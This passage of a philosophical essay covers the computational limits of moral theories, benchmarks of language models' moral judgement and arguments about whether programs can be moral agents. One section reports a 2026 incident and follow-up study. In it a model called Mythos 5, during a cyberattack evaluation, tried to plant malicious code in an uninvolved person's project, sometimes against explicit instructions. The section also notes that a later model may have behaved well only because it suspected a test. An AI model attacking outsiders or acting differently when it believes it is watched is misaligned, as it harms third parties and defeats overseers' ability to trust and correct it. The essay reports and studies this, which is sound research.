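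The model also shows how many steps ahead it is enough to look, provided that later welfare counts for less. Suppose welfare at each step lies between 0 and 1, and each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Numbering the steps from 0, the largest possible total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The steps after step 20 can add at most 0.9²¹ × 10 ≈ 1.09, or about 11 per cent of the largest possible total. If one act's total up to and including step 20 exceeds another's by more than this maximum, later steps cannot reverse their order.

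This convenient result depends on the controversial moral assumption that later suffering counts for less. If each step is a year, a discount factor of 0.9 means that suffering 20 years from now counts for about an eighth as much as the same suffering today. With a factor of 0.99, stopping after step 20 could leave out 81 per cent of the largest possible total. If future people count as much as present ones, there may be no safe place to stop. The simple formula for the amount of computation also leaves out the work of comparing plans. With two options at each of 20 steps, there are 1,048,576 plans, so looking further ahead may take far more computation than the formula suggests.

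Kanwal and colleagues describe ethical theories as strategies for spending the budget, though they call their descriptions caricatures. Utilitarians consider many people and add up their welfare. Contractualists consider a few people but examine each one's objections in depth. Virtuous people calculate nothing at the time and rely on dispositions they have already learned. On this account, people who share values may still disagree because they spend their effort differently.

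That probably explains some disagreements, such as that between the short-sighted moderator and the far-sighted one, but not the disagreement between utilitarians and contractualists. Suppose one policy gives Ann a benefit of 10 and Ben nothing, and another gives each of them 4. A utilitarian prefers the first because its total is 10 rather than 8. The model's contractualist, who gives priority to the person with the strongest complaint, prefers the second. Each can work out the answer in a moment, and unlimited computing power would not make them agree. The model measures every strategy's regret against a sum of welfare, so the contractualist's verdict counts as a mistake from the start.

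### Duties nobody can compute

Stenseke ends with what he calls the moral tractability thesis, which extends to morality the idea that human thinking is limited to tractable problems. As a claim about psychology, it helps test theories of moral judgement. If the brain computes its verdicts, a theory must be wrong if it says people can solve an intractable problem exactly, however large the problem gets. But the test is weaker for small problems. Someone with five possible projects could compare all 31 combinations.

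The same idea suggests an argument about what people ought to do:

1. People have a duty to do something only if they can do it.
2. Nobody can find the best set of 60 interacting projects in time.
3. So nobody has a duty to fund the best set.

The conclusion does not follow, because finding the best set is different from funding it. The charity's director could fund it by signing the right cheques, but she does not know which ones they are. Similarly, someone who does not know a safe's combination is physically able to turn the dial to the right numbers. To repair the argument, a defender must add that people have a duty to do something only if they can also find out what it is.

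Many consequentialists would reject that requirement. They distinguish what makes an act right from how people should decide, so the best set can be the right one to fund even if the director should use a greedy algorithm. Stenseke thinks the results may show that consequentialism works better as an ideal than as a method, but he asks what use a moral theory is if it cannot guide decisions. An ideal can still help the director compare options, since she can see that the well and the clinic together do more good than all three projects, even though she could not find the best set of 60.

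The argument is more convincing about blame. It would be unfair to blame the director for missing a set that nobody could have found in time, but fair to blame her for ignoring a better set that someone had shown her. How good her excuse is also depends on her equipment. With 30 projects and a formula for their benefits, a director working by hand has a good excuse for missing the best set, while one with a fast computer has hardly any.

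## What do the moral judgements of language models show?

A language model can give a verdict on a moral case in seconds, so producing such verdicts takes a practical amount of computation. Nobody programmed the rules behind these verdicts. Language models therefore let researchers test directly whether a program can judge right and wrong as people do. Earlier programs such as MedEthEx allowed this test only for a few kinds of dilemma.

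### Where the verdicts come from

A language model is a large neural network that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Training begins with random weights and an enormous collection of writing. For each word in the collection, the penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that word, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty. For example, in the passage "He read her diary without asking, which was wrong," the penalty for the last word is about 3.0 if the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.05, and about 0.7 if it gives a probability of 0.5.

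People's writing is full of accusations, excuses and advice. To predict it well, a network has to learn which facts tend to go with which verdicts, and nobody needs to label the text as a moral lesson for this to happen. Developers then train the model on sample answers and on people's choices between pairs of answers, which makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. Some developers also train it on written principles, but applying a principle such as "avoid serious harm" takes judgement, which the model also has to get from training.

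Zhu and Lazar (2026) recall in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that many people used to think a machine would need a moral theory written in a programming language, or some undiscovered equivalent of human moral learning, to reason morally. General training on text turned out to be enough for at least some moral reasoning, though researchers still disagree about how much.

### Delphi and the rules of the queue

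One early attempt was Delphi, a language model that researchers trained further on 1.7 million moral judgements. Users typed in a situation and Delphi returned a verdict. Models of this kind matched people's verdicts in roughly 70 to 85 per cent of test cases, but those cases resembled the ones they were trained on.

For *When to Make Exceptions* (2022), Jin, Levine and colleagues wrote 148 cases that were unlikely to appear in any training text. In 66, someone wants to jump a queue. In 54, a stranger offers a man money or threatens him to get him to damage his neighbour's property. The other 28 take place at a summer camp that has banned jumping into the pool with a big splash, because the water ruins the children's art or the noise distracts them. People's answers depended on small details. Of those asked, 88 per cent would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar go to the front of the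 queue, but only 5 per cent would do the same for someone whose flight leaves in three hours.

Most people kept to the rule in 90 of the 148 cases, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 61 per cent of the time.

| Program | Correct verdicts | Share of mistakes that were too strict |
|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 61 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Delphi | 61 per cent | 98 per cent |
| InstructGPT, asked directly | 64 per cent | 99 per cent |
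| InstructGPT, asked in steps | 66 per cent | 67 per cent |

For the last row, the researchers first asked InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, what the rule was for and who would gain or lose if someone broke it, then asked for a verdict. These questions raised its accuracy by just two points but stopped it from forbidding almost everything.

When asked directly, InstructGPT gave explanations that quoted the rule and ignored the special circumstances in 79 per cent of cases. For example, it would not let children splash into the pool even when there was no art class to disturb. It was also hardly better than chance at telling whether an act would defeat the purpose of a rule. In 2022, then, a sceptic could fairly say that these models had learned the wording of common rules without learning when the rules apply.

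### A moral Turing test

In Turing's test for machine intelligence, a computer passes if judges cannot tell its answers from a person's. The philosopher Colin Allen and colleagues proposed a moral version. Because judges might recognise a machine by answers that were too good, they also suggested a comparative test, in which judges say whose answers are morally better.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried both on 286 American adults. The participants read ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or was not wrong. Five of the acts were moral offences, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. A student had written one passage in each pair and the language model GPT-4 had written the other, but the participants did not know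 this at first.

Participants rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, rational, trustworthy and fair, and its author as more virtuous and a better person. They also agreed with GPT-4 more often, but saw no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. When the researchers revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair, participants identified it about 71 per cent of the time. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one, perhaps partly because its answers were better. Many participants also mentioned its choice of words and the length of its answers.

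GPT-4's lead was moderate. On average, participants agreed with it in about two more of the ten cases than with the student. But the students' passages were the best from a group of 68 people, while GPT-4's were its first attempts. A more serious limitation is that almost everyone already knows armed robbery is wrong, so the test mostly measured how well the explanations read. Aharoni and colleagues worry that people may accept bad moral advice from a model because it is so well written.

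### Why tidy cases are a weak test

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviews 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral abilities of language models. In 52 of them, researchers compared the models' verdicts with reference answers, usually people's. Such agreement can be misleading, because a model may reach the right verdict by relying on the wrong feature of a case.

Suppose a model is trained on many stories in which someone secretly reads another person's letters without permission, and many in which someone reads letters aloud because the owner asked. It might learn that consent matters, or only that the word "secretly" tends to appear with "wrong".

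| Case | Verdict based on consent | Verdict based on the word "secretly" |
|---|---|---|
| Ben secretly reads Ann's letters without permission | wrong | wrong |
| Ann has broken her glasses and asks Ben to read her letters to her | fine | fine |
| Ben reads them to her as she asked, but is secretly bored | fine | wrong |
| Ben opens Ann's letters in front of her and ignores her protests | wrong | fine |

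Both methods give the same answers in typical cases, like those in the top two rows, so only unusual cases can distinguish them. Albrecht and colleagues showed that the danger is real in 2022, when they reversed models' verdicts by rewording cases without changing anything morally relevant.

Tidy cases also leave out much of the work of moral judgement, which is noticing the facts that matter. A researcher who writes "a patient's husband may be pressuring her to refuse treatment" has already found the important fact. A nurse on the ward has to notice it amid distractions such as the lunch trolley and noise from the next bed. Snoswell and colleagues compare the usual tests to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and marking it on the rest. They found only one paper that gave models anything like raw information to sort through.

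A third problem is that people's verdicts may not form a sensible standard when combined. Suppose three people consider whether Rosa must pay a man £100. All three agree that she must pay if she promised to and nobody threatened her, but they disagree about the facts.

| | Did she promise? | Was she free from threats? | Must she pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
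| Cal | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A program that copied the majority on every question would hold that Rosa freely promised to pay, that such promises bind her, and that she need not pay. Snoswell and colleagues think researchers should instead ask whether a model is reasonable. A reasonable judge stays within the range of acceptable verdicts, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. This is a better standard for disputed cases, but deciding which verdicts are acceptable still requires a moral judgement.

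### When models have to find the relevant facts

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested whether models do worse when nobody picks out the important facts for them. Six models and a group of ordinary people read moral cases, listed the features that mattered, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Hundreds of other people then compared the answers in pairs without being told who wrote them.

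The first experiment used 12 published cases. No model did significantly worse than the human group on any of the five tasks, and four of the six did better at identifying what mattered. The second used 12 new cases based on real-life stories, with the morally loaded words removed and the important facts mixed in with irrelevant ones. On these, three of the six models did significantly worse than people at identifying what mattered, and the other three did about as well as people.

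The researchers gave each source of answers a score, with the human group at 0. They converted each model's score into the chance that a judge prefers its answer to a human one, using the same kind of formula that turned values into probabilities in the shock experiments.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025, scored 0.14 for identifying relevant features on the published cases and −0.35 on the new ones. These scores mean that judges would prefer its answer to a person's in 53 per cent of comparisons on the first set and 41 per cent on the second.

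The cause of the drop is less clear, because the two sets of cases differed in several ways. The published cases may have been in the models' training data, and the new ones had plainer wording and more irrelevant detail. The researchers also compared the best of several human answers to each case with each model's first answer. Professional philosophers, who took part in the second experiment, did no better than the other people. Either philosophers have no special skill at such cases or the judges could not recognise it. The study shows that success on tidy cases can exaggerate a model's ability, but it does not establish that models cannot find what matters.

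### Models from 2026

Results for newer models are more encouraging. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, gave a thousand short moral cases to eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and asked them to list the relevant features. They then repeated the cases with distractions that should not affect which facts matter, such as an unrelated sad or cheerful story, irrelevant details, or an old conversation about something else.

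To compare the lists, they used a program that turns text into a string of numbers, with similar strings for texts with similar meanings. A similarity of 1 means that two strings point in the same direction. The models' lists with and without distractions had average similarities between 0.80 and 0.86, while their lists for unrelated cases averaged 0.57 to 0.69. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the list was about. A much smaller model did far worse, which suggests that the measure can detect failure.

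The test measures how consistent a model's judgements are, not whether they are correct, so a model that overlooked the same important fact every time would still score well. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases and added the irrelevant details, so these details may have been easier to ignore than those in real life.

Zhu and Lazar offer a different argument for the models. In an earlier study, philosophers wrote marking schemes for a large set of dilemmas, listing what a good answer should consider. Essays by three leading models earned only 68 to 72 per cent. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write their own marking schemes, these covered 84 to 89 per cent of what the philosophers had listed and added many relevant points that the philosophers had left out.

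This suggests that the models know more than their essays showed. But four small models also covered 81 to 86 per cent with such lists, though their essays had earned less than 60 per cent. If weak models do almost as well as strong ones, writing the lists probably requires knowing what kinds of thing can matter, but not much skill in applying that knowledge. Zhu and Lazar also distinguish these two abilities.

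Other studies suggest that models may be worse at weighing morally relevant features than at listing them. According to Zhu and Lazar, Shaw and colleagues found in 2026 that unrelated emotional stories could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. The same stories had barely altered the lists of relevant features. The two results are compatible if a sad story changes how much weight a model gives a consideration but not whether the model mentions it. Researchers could check this by asking the same models for both a list and a verdict.

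Zhu and Lazar also cite a 2025 study in which Cheung and colleagues found amplified cognitive biases in models' moral decisions. A cognitive bias is a systematic error, such as giving a different answer when only the wording of a choice has changed. A model that has a human bias in a stronger form is neither judging well nor imitating people accurately.

### Judging and acting

All these tests record a model's verdicts on cases. In July 2026, an accident showed how a model's verdicts can differ from its acts. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a test of how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks. One of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to slip malicious code into a software project run by a real person who had nothing to do with the test. The attempt did no actual harm.

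In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation. They added more and more evidence to the model's notes on its work so far that the target was a real outsider. Then they either let the model carry on or stopped it and asked about the target. As the evidence increased, Mythos 5 said more often, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it was allowed to carry on, it attacked as often as before. It sometimes attacked even when explicitly told not to.

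Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they would answer, if asked, that an attack would do harm. For three of the six, this inconsistency was clear only with some wordings of the question.

Part of the explanation may be that asking a model whether an attack would hurt someone draws its attention to the fact that matters, whereas a model in the middle of a long task has to think of it unprompted. In many of the runs that ended in an attack, the model's written reasoning never mentioned real harm. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in other runs the model did mention harm and then dismissed it on poor grounds. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the project's owner was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too.

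Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks, and so favoured reasoning that allowed them to continue, but they admit that their evidence is indirect. They studied only cybersecurity tasks, in simulations that some models recognised as simulations. A later model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack in the recreated incident, but its reasoning referred more often to a possible test of its conduct, so it may have behaved well because it suspected one.

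People also act against their judgement and make excuses. Someone who wants a cheap bicycle may persuade himself that it probably isn't stolen. So the gap between a model's verdicts and its behaviour does not prove that the verdicts are empty, any more than the buyer's excuse proves that he has no view about theft. It does show that a program can reproduce moral judgement much better than moral behaviour. The same network computed both the answer and the attack. The failure was in the training, which had produced good answers to questions about harm but not conduct to match.

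### Computed or imitated?

Language models compute moral judgements in the sense that each verdict results from multiplying and adding numbers. A giant look-up table would also compute them, so it matters more that these programs are small enough to run and can judge cases that nobody had written down before. This is strong evidence against the view that moral distinctions have no pattern a machine could learn. It also counts against Hubert Dreyfus's prediction that networks without human needs and bodies would not generalise as people do. It is weaker evidence against Queloz, who argued only that ethics would be harder to learn than geography.

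A sceptic can reply that the models merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a version of this worry from a *Nature* paper by Haas and colleagues, who distinguish moral performance (giving acceptable answers) from moral competence (giving them for morally appropriate reasons). A model might have the first without the second, producing a facsimile of moral reasoning.

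Children learn from other people's verdicts too, so learning that way does not by itself make something a facsimile. That depends on what the learner picks up. A child who had learned only that "secretly" goes with "wrong" would not understand why Ben should leave Ann's letters alone. By this standard, InstructGPT in 2022 was largely imitating, because it repeated rules in cases where their purpose did not apply. The models from 2026 look better, since they identify roughly the same relevant features when the surrounding text changes.

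Haas and colleagues raise a further difficulty, summarised in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). A model can answer from several incompatible moral points of view, depending on what someone asks for. It might condemn a lie when asked for a Kantian view and defend it when asked for a utilitarian one. A philosophy teacher can do this too, but we can usually find out which view she holds and lives by. A model may not have a single set of moral verdicts of its own.

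Most published tests cannot tell competence from imitation. Snoswell and colleagues found that none of the 69 papers they reviewed had checked whether the reasons a model gave were what actually led to its verdict. But some experiments could tell them apart, at least in part:

- **Change the stated reason.** If a model condemns Ben because Ann did not consent, researchers can add her consent and leave everything else alone. The verdict should change. It should stay the same when they change a detail that the model called irrelevant.
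- **Leave a subject out of training.** Researchers could train a model on text with no discussion of queues, then ask it about the diabetic and the traveller. Good verdicts could not then be copies of what people had written about queues.
- **Interfere with the network.** Researchers could look for the part of a network that represents intention, disrupt it and see whether the model becomes more lenient about failed attempts at harm, as people did in Liane Young's experiment.
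- **Watch what the model does.** A long task could contain a morally important fact that nobody mentions. A competent model would notice it and act on it without being asked.

The experiment on the network could also provide better evidence about people than a model's agreement with their verdicts does. If the same kinds of disruption caused the same kinds of mistake in brains and networks, that would be some reason to think they reach their verdicts in similar ways.

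## Is a program that behaves morally a moral agent?

Suppose a program passed all these tests and always did what a good person would do. On a crisis line, for example, it would give wise advice, keep callers' secrets and send an ambulance when someone's life was in danger. Some philosophers argue that it would still not be a moral agent, because it would understand nothing, or have no reasons, feelings or freedom of its own.

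### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines sitting in a locked room with a rulebook in English and piles of Chinese writing that he cannot read. When Chinese symbols come in, the rules tell him which symbols to send out, identifying them only by shape. The people outside are asking questions, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

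Suppose the rulebook is the crisis line's program. A woman writes in Chinese that her father is dying and does not know it, and asks whether she should tell him. Searle matches the shapes and sends back a reply that helps her a great deal. He has no idea that anyone is dying, so he can hardly have been kind to her. If a computer running the program has nothing that Searle lacks, it would not be kind either.

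According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a larger system, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a stronger version, the virtual mind reply, which says that running the program might create a mind that is neither Searle nor the room. If someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answer will not give Searle's height or his breakfast. So if anyone understands the question, it is someone other than Searle, and his failure to understand it is not evidence that nobody does. This would still be true if Searle memorised the rules, since there might then be two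 minds in his head.

The encyclopedia extends the point to guilt. If the program controls a giant robot that smashes much of Tokyo while Searle, unaware of this, follows the rules in his room, he is not guilty of homicide, because the acts are not his. By the same reasoning, he deserves no credit for comforting the woman, but someone else might. The reply shows that Searle has not proved that the program creates no understanding, but it gives no reason to think the program does create any. Searle complains that his critics simply assume that it does.

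### Simulated kindness

Searle expects no more from simulated understanding than from a simulated storm, or from a simulation of lactation, which produces no milk.

This comparison works less well for moral conduct. A simulated donation moves no money, but a program with access to a bank account can make a real one. When the crisis line sends an ambulance, a real one arrives. So the program does help people, though it might only simulate the understanding and concern that normally lie behind the help.

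Searle accepts that a machine could have these, because he thinks that brains are machines and that an artificial brain with the same causal powers would think too. But he denies that copying the pattern of a brain's activity would be enough. He thinks that if a man opened and closed valves in a huge set of water pipes, in the same pattern as a Chinese speaker's neurons fire, neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

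Several philosophers have answered by imagining a gradual change from neurons to chips. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, develops this into an argument about conscious experience:

1. Suppose that a robot whose chips were organised exactly like a person's neurons would experience nothing.
2. Imagine that surgeons replace the person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour never changes.
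3. The person has vivid experiences at the start and none at the end, so experience must either vanish suddenly or fade.
4. If it vanished suddenly, swapping a single neuron for a chip and back again could switch all experience off and on. This is very hard to believe.
5. If it faded, there would be a stage at which the person saw dull pink while watching players in bright red shirts, yet sincerely judged the colour to be bright red. A rational, attentive person would be wrong about almost everything they were experiencing, which is also hard to believe.
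6. So the robot probably does have experiences.

Suppose a volunteer on the crisis line has this operation over a year. She continues to comfort callers and notices no change. Anyone who thinks she was a moral agent in January but not in December has to explain which chips made the difference, or how she could have gradually lost her agency without noticing.

Her word does not prove that she feels anything, because the chips would make her say the same things either way. Chalmers relies instead on how unlikely it is that she would be so badly mistaken about her own experience, and he does not regard the argument as a proof. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that Chalmers's principle also allows that only neurons and similar cells may be able to have the organisation that consciousness needs. In that case, no chip could do a neuron's job, and the operation would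 be impossible.

The argument also covers only machines that reproduce the brain's causal organisation in fine detail. The giant look-up table does not do this, nor does a language model that merely gives the same answers as a person. Someone could therefore accept Chalmers's argument and still doubt that the crisis line's program feels anything.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have a second argument against autonomous weapons, which does not depend on whether morality can be stated as rules. As *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* summarises it, a weapon might make decisions as well as any human and still be unable to act for the right reasons.

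Purves and colleagues compare an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier who kills only enemy fighters, as the laws of war require, but does not care about the moral reasons for sparing everyone else. Most people would be uneasy about sending him to war, and more uneasy about a policy of recruiting thousands like him. Purves and colleagues think that acting for a reason requires some attitude towards it, such as believing that it counts in favour of the act, and that machines have no such attitudes. They accept that much better results could outweigh this objection.

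A fact can explain what someone does without being their reason for doing it. *Do Robots Act for Reasons?* gives the example of someone who misses a lecture because they overslept. Oversleeping explains the absence, but it was not the person's reason for staying away. If they see a doctor because they keep oversleeping, that fact is their reason for going. Similarly, a sensor reading may explain why a weapon held its fire, but this leaves open whether the weapon could hold its fire for the reason that the person in front of it is a civilian.

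Many philosophers define beliefs and desires by what they do, and on such accounts it could. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, gives the example of Kaitlyn, who believes that Switzerland is a country. There is nothing it feels like to believe this, but the belief helps to explain why she takes her passport to Zurich. Semler describes three things an agent must do to respond to moral reasons, and illustrates the first two with a man choosing his way home:

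- He notices that the shorter route would injure a bystander.
- He treats the injury as counting against that route.
- He can change his decision when the reasons change.

None of these requirements seems to involve a feeling, but meeting them takes more than giving the right verdict when asked. Mythos 5 failed the third because it did not attack less often as evidence grew that its target was a real outsider.

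The sociopath might still seem to meet all three, yet people would be uneasy about him. This may be partly because they suspect he spares civilians only to avoid a court martial. If so, he is responding to the punishment and not to the civilians' lives, and he may behave differently when nobody is watching. A soldier who felt nothing, yet spared civilians because they had lives to lose, would be less disturbing.

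*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) offers a different reply. Real soldiers sometimes kill for bad reasons, such as hatred, which a machine without reasons cannot do. The essay concludes that such machines are preferable even to soldiers who will probably act for the right reasons. This conclusion depends on how much worse a bad reason is than no reason. Suppose 90 soldiers out of 100 act for the right reasons and 10 act out of hatred. If each good reason adds 1 to the moral value of what they do, and each bad one subtracts *w*, the soldiers score 90 − 10*w* and the machines score 0. The machines are preferable only if *w* is greater than 9.

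Civilians in a war zone would probably care more about who gets killed than about the reasons behind it. Purves and colleagues consider a landmine that can recognise civilians and spare them. They accept that their objection, that a weapon like this acts without the right reasons, applies to this mine and not to an ordinary one, because only this mine chooses whom to kill. They also accept that sparing civilians would make it morally better in that respect. If it is also better overall, acting without the right reasons cannot be a very serious fault in a mine.

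### Does a moral agent have to feel?

The philosopher Kenneth Himma argues that a moral agent must be able to deliberate and understand, and that both require consciousness. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues more specifically that a moral agent must be sentient, or able to feel pleasure and pain. A moral zombie is an imaginary being that acts exactly as people do but feels nothing. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it is hurting her, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it has responded to her reason, since it does not know what pain is. For such a being, values are at most items on a list, each with a numerical weight.

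Véliz does not require a moral agent to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because they know what some pain is like. Semler asks why knowing a little should be enough when knowing nothing is not. A person who has only ever felt ordinary sadness does not thereby know what depression is like, and nobody knows what it is like for an octopus to suffer. Yet people can understand why depression matters and why it is wrong to torment an octopus. According to Semler, moral understanding consists of abilities such as these:

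- following someone else's explanation of why an act is wrong
- explaining it in one's own words
- drawing the right conclusion about a similar but different case

A being could have all of these without feeling anything. But everyone in Semler's examples has felt something, and Semler admits that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness. Someone with a little experience may not know what depression is like but may still know from that experience that suffering is bad. A being that had never felt anything could learn this only from others. Semler would reply that learning it from others is enough to act on it. That seems right for deciding what to do, but it is less clear that learning it from others gives the being the same understanding of what it has done to someone it has hurt.

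Véliz also points to psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent but feel no guilt. The philosopher Elisa Aaltola has argued that they are good at working out what others feel but bad at sharing those feelings, while autistic people tend to have the opposite difficulty. Since autistic people are clearly moral agents, this suggests that moral agency depends on sharing feelings. But psychopaths also have other problems, including difficulty governing their own conduct rationally, and they may be moral agents who behave badly. Their case therefore does not show how the loss of feeling alone would affect moral agency.

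Véliz follows David Hume in holding that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone to act morally and that passions are also needed. Semler replies that a desire for other people to be well off could motivate moral action without any feeling attached. A being that got no pleasure from satisfying its own desires might even have more desires about others than about itself.

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders avoid the dispute by requiring less of a moral agent. On their 2004 account of "mind-less morality", as Véliz reports it, an agent is accountable for any good or evil of which it is the source, but is responsible only if it has the right intentions. The crisis line would therefore be accountable for harm caused by its dangerous advice, and its operators could correct it or switch it off without first deciding whether it has a mind. Véliz objects that a tornado also does harm without human help.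 Floridi and Sanders can exclude the tornado because they also require an agent to be able to change its own way of working in response to events. Their definition is useful for finding which part of a system to correct. But it counts a program as a moral agent even when nobody could fairly blame it, so it leaves open whether a program could ever deserve blame.

### Nobody chooses their first program

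The argument from freedom starts from the fact that people design machines. *The moral case for the development of autonomous weapon systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) holds that near-future weapons will lack moral autonomy because they inherit their goals from people and cannot choose the principles they act on. On this view, such a weapon can malfunction but cannot commit a war crime. However, inherited goals may still be an agent's own, as a soldier's or a nurse's are. Véliz argues separately that algorithms could not have acted otherwise, given their design and input.

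Compatibilists, including Hume, reply that human choices also have causes, such as genes, upbringing and the state of the brain a moment before. They hold that an act can still be free if it comes from the person's own wishes and judgement rather than from compulsion. On this view, someone could have acted otherwise if she would have done so had she seen good reason to. A program can meet this condition. Suppose the crisis line normally keeps callers' secrets, but alerts the police when a caller says he is about to hurt his son. It would have kept the secret if the boy had not been in danger.

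Anyone who thinks a free choice must have no fixed cause will reject this, but removing the fixed cause doesn't seem to make a program responsible. Programmers can make a program choose at random between keeping a secret and revealing it. Its design and input then no longer fix its output, yet it is no more responsible than before.

The harder objection is that someone else deliberately made the program as it is. If a hypnotist gives a woman an irresistible wish to steal, most people would excuse her, even though she is doing what she wants. One answer is that the hypnotist bypasses her judgement, whereas a well-designed program still weighs reasons and changes its conduct to fit them. Parents also shape their children on purpose, and those children grow up to be responsible adults. But a developer might reverse a program's values overnight by retraining a network, which parents cannot do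 to an adult. That gives developers a large share of responsibility for what their programs do, but it does not rule out the programs having some too.

### Would these arguments count against people too?

If human brains compute, some of these arguments threaten human moral agency as well.

| What the program supposedly lacks | Would it count against people, if their brains compute? |
|---|---|
| Understanding, because running a program is not enough | Only if computing is all that produces their understanding |
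| Attitudes, and so reasons | No, because people have attitudes |
| Feelings | No, because people have feelings |
| A choice that causes did not fix | Yes, and even if their brains do not compute |
| A character that nobody else designed | Only against people someone has designed or brainwashed |

Only the first row is aimed specifically at programs. Searle accepts that brains run programs, because he thinks almost everything does under some description. To keep his argument without denying that people understand, he must hold that some other property of the brain produces understanding. He compares understanding to photosynthesis, which depends on particular chemicals, and leaves it to science to discover the property. If brains turned out to understand because of the computations they carry out, his argument would fail.

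The rows about attitudes and feelings exclude only programs that lack them, so ruling out every possible program requires a separate argument that all programs lack them. By contrast, the argument that the halting problem prevents a program from being a moral agent would apply equally to a brain that computes.

### Blame and trust

Véliz's main practical worry is that blaming programs lets the people behind them escape blame. If a hospital's program recommends a fatal dose, the family should be able to hold accountable the people who built it, bought it and failed to check it. Locking a robot in a cell would only look like punishment, because the robot does not value its freedom. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has warned of the opposite danger, that when an autonomous weapon kills a civilian by mistake, there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible.

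These are good reasons to keep makers and users legally responsible, whether or not programs are agents. But they are not evidence about whether a program is an agent, since it could be one even if admitting it had bad effects. Sharing responsibility also need not reduce it. An officer who orders a massacre is not less guilty because the soldiers who carry it out are guilty too.

Blame also does several different jobs, and a program that feels nothing could take part in some of them.

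| What blame is for | Would it work on a program that felt nothing? |
|---|---|
| Getting an explanation | Yes, if the reasons it gives are the ones that moved it |
| Improving its conduct | Yes, if it can learn from criticism |
| Getting compensation | Only from its owner or an insurer, unless it can own money |
| Making it feel guilty | No |

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* emphasises the second of these. It argues that engineers should build military robots to recognise blame and respond to it appropriately, because the robots will sometimes make mistakes. Blame would then be useful for correcting the robots, but its usefulness would not show that they deserved it.

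Trust is a different problem. The example assumes that the crisis line always does what a good person would do, but in practice nobody can verify that. People have to predict how someone will behave from limited experience, and knowing that person's motives helps. The man who hands in a wallet because a camera is recording may keep the next one he finds. Similarly, the operators need to know whether the program sends ambulances to save lives or to score well in tests, because that affects what it will do when it judges that it is unobserved. They can investigate this by changing its circumstances and examining its workings, without first settling whether it is conscious.

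People want more than prediction from those they trust. Semler allows that some decisions, such as sentencing a criminal, may call for a conscious judge even if an unconscious one could be a moral agent, though this would need an argument. Callers to a crisis line may likewise want a listener who cares about them, and feel deceived if they learn that they were talking to a program, however good its advice was. Operators should therefore tell callers at the start that the listener is a program.
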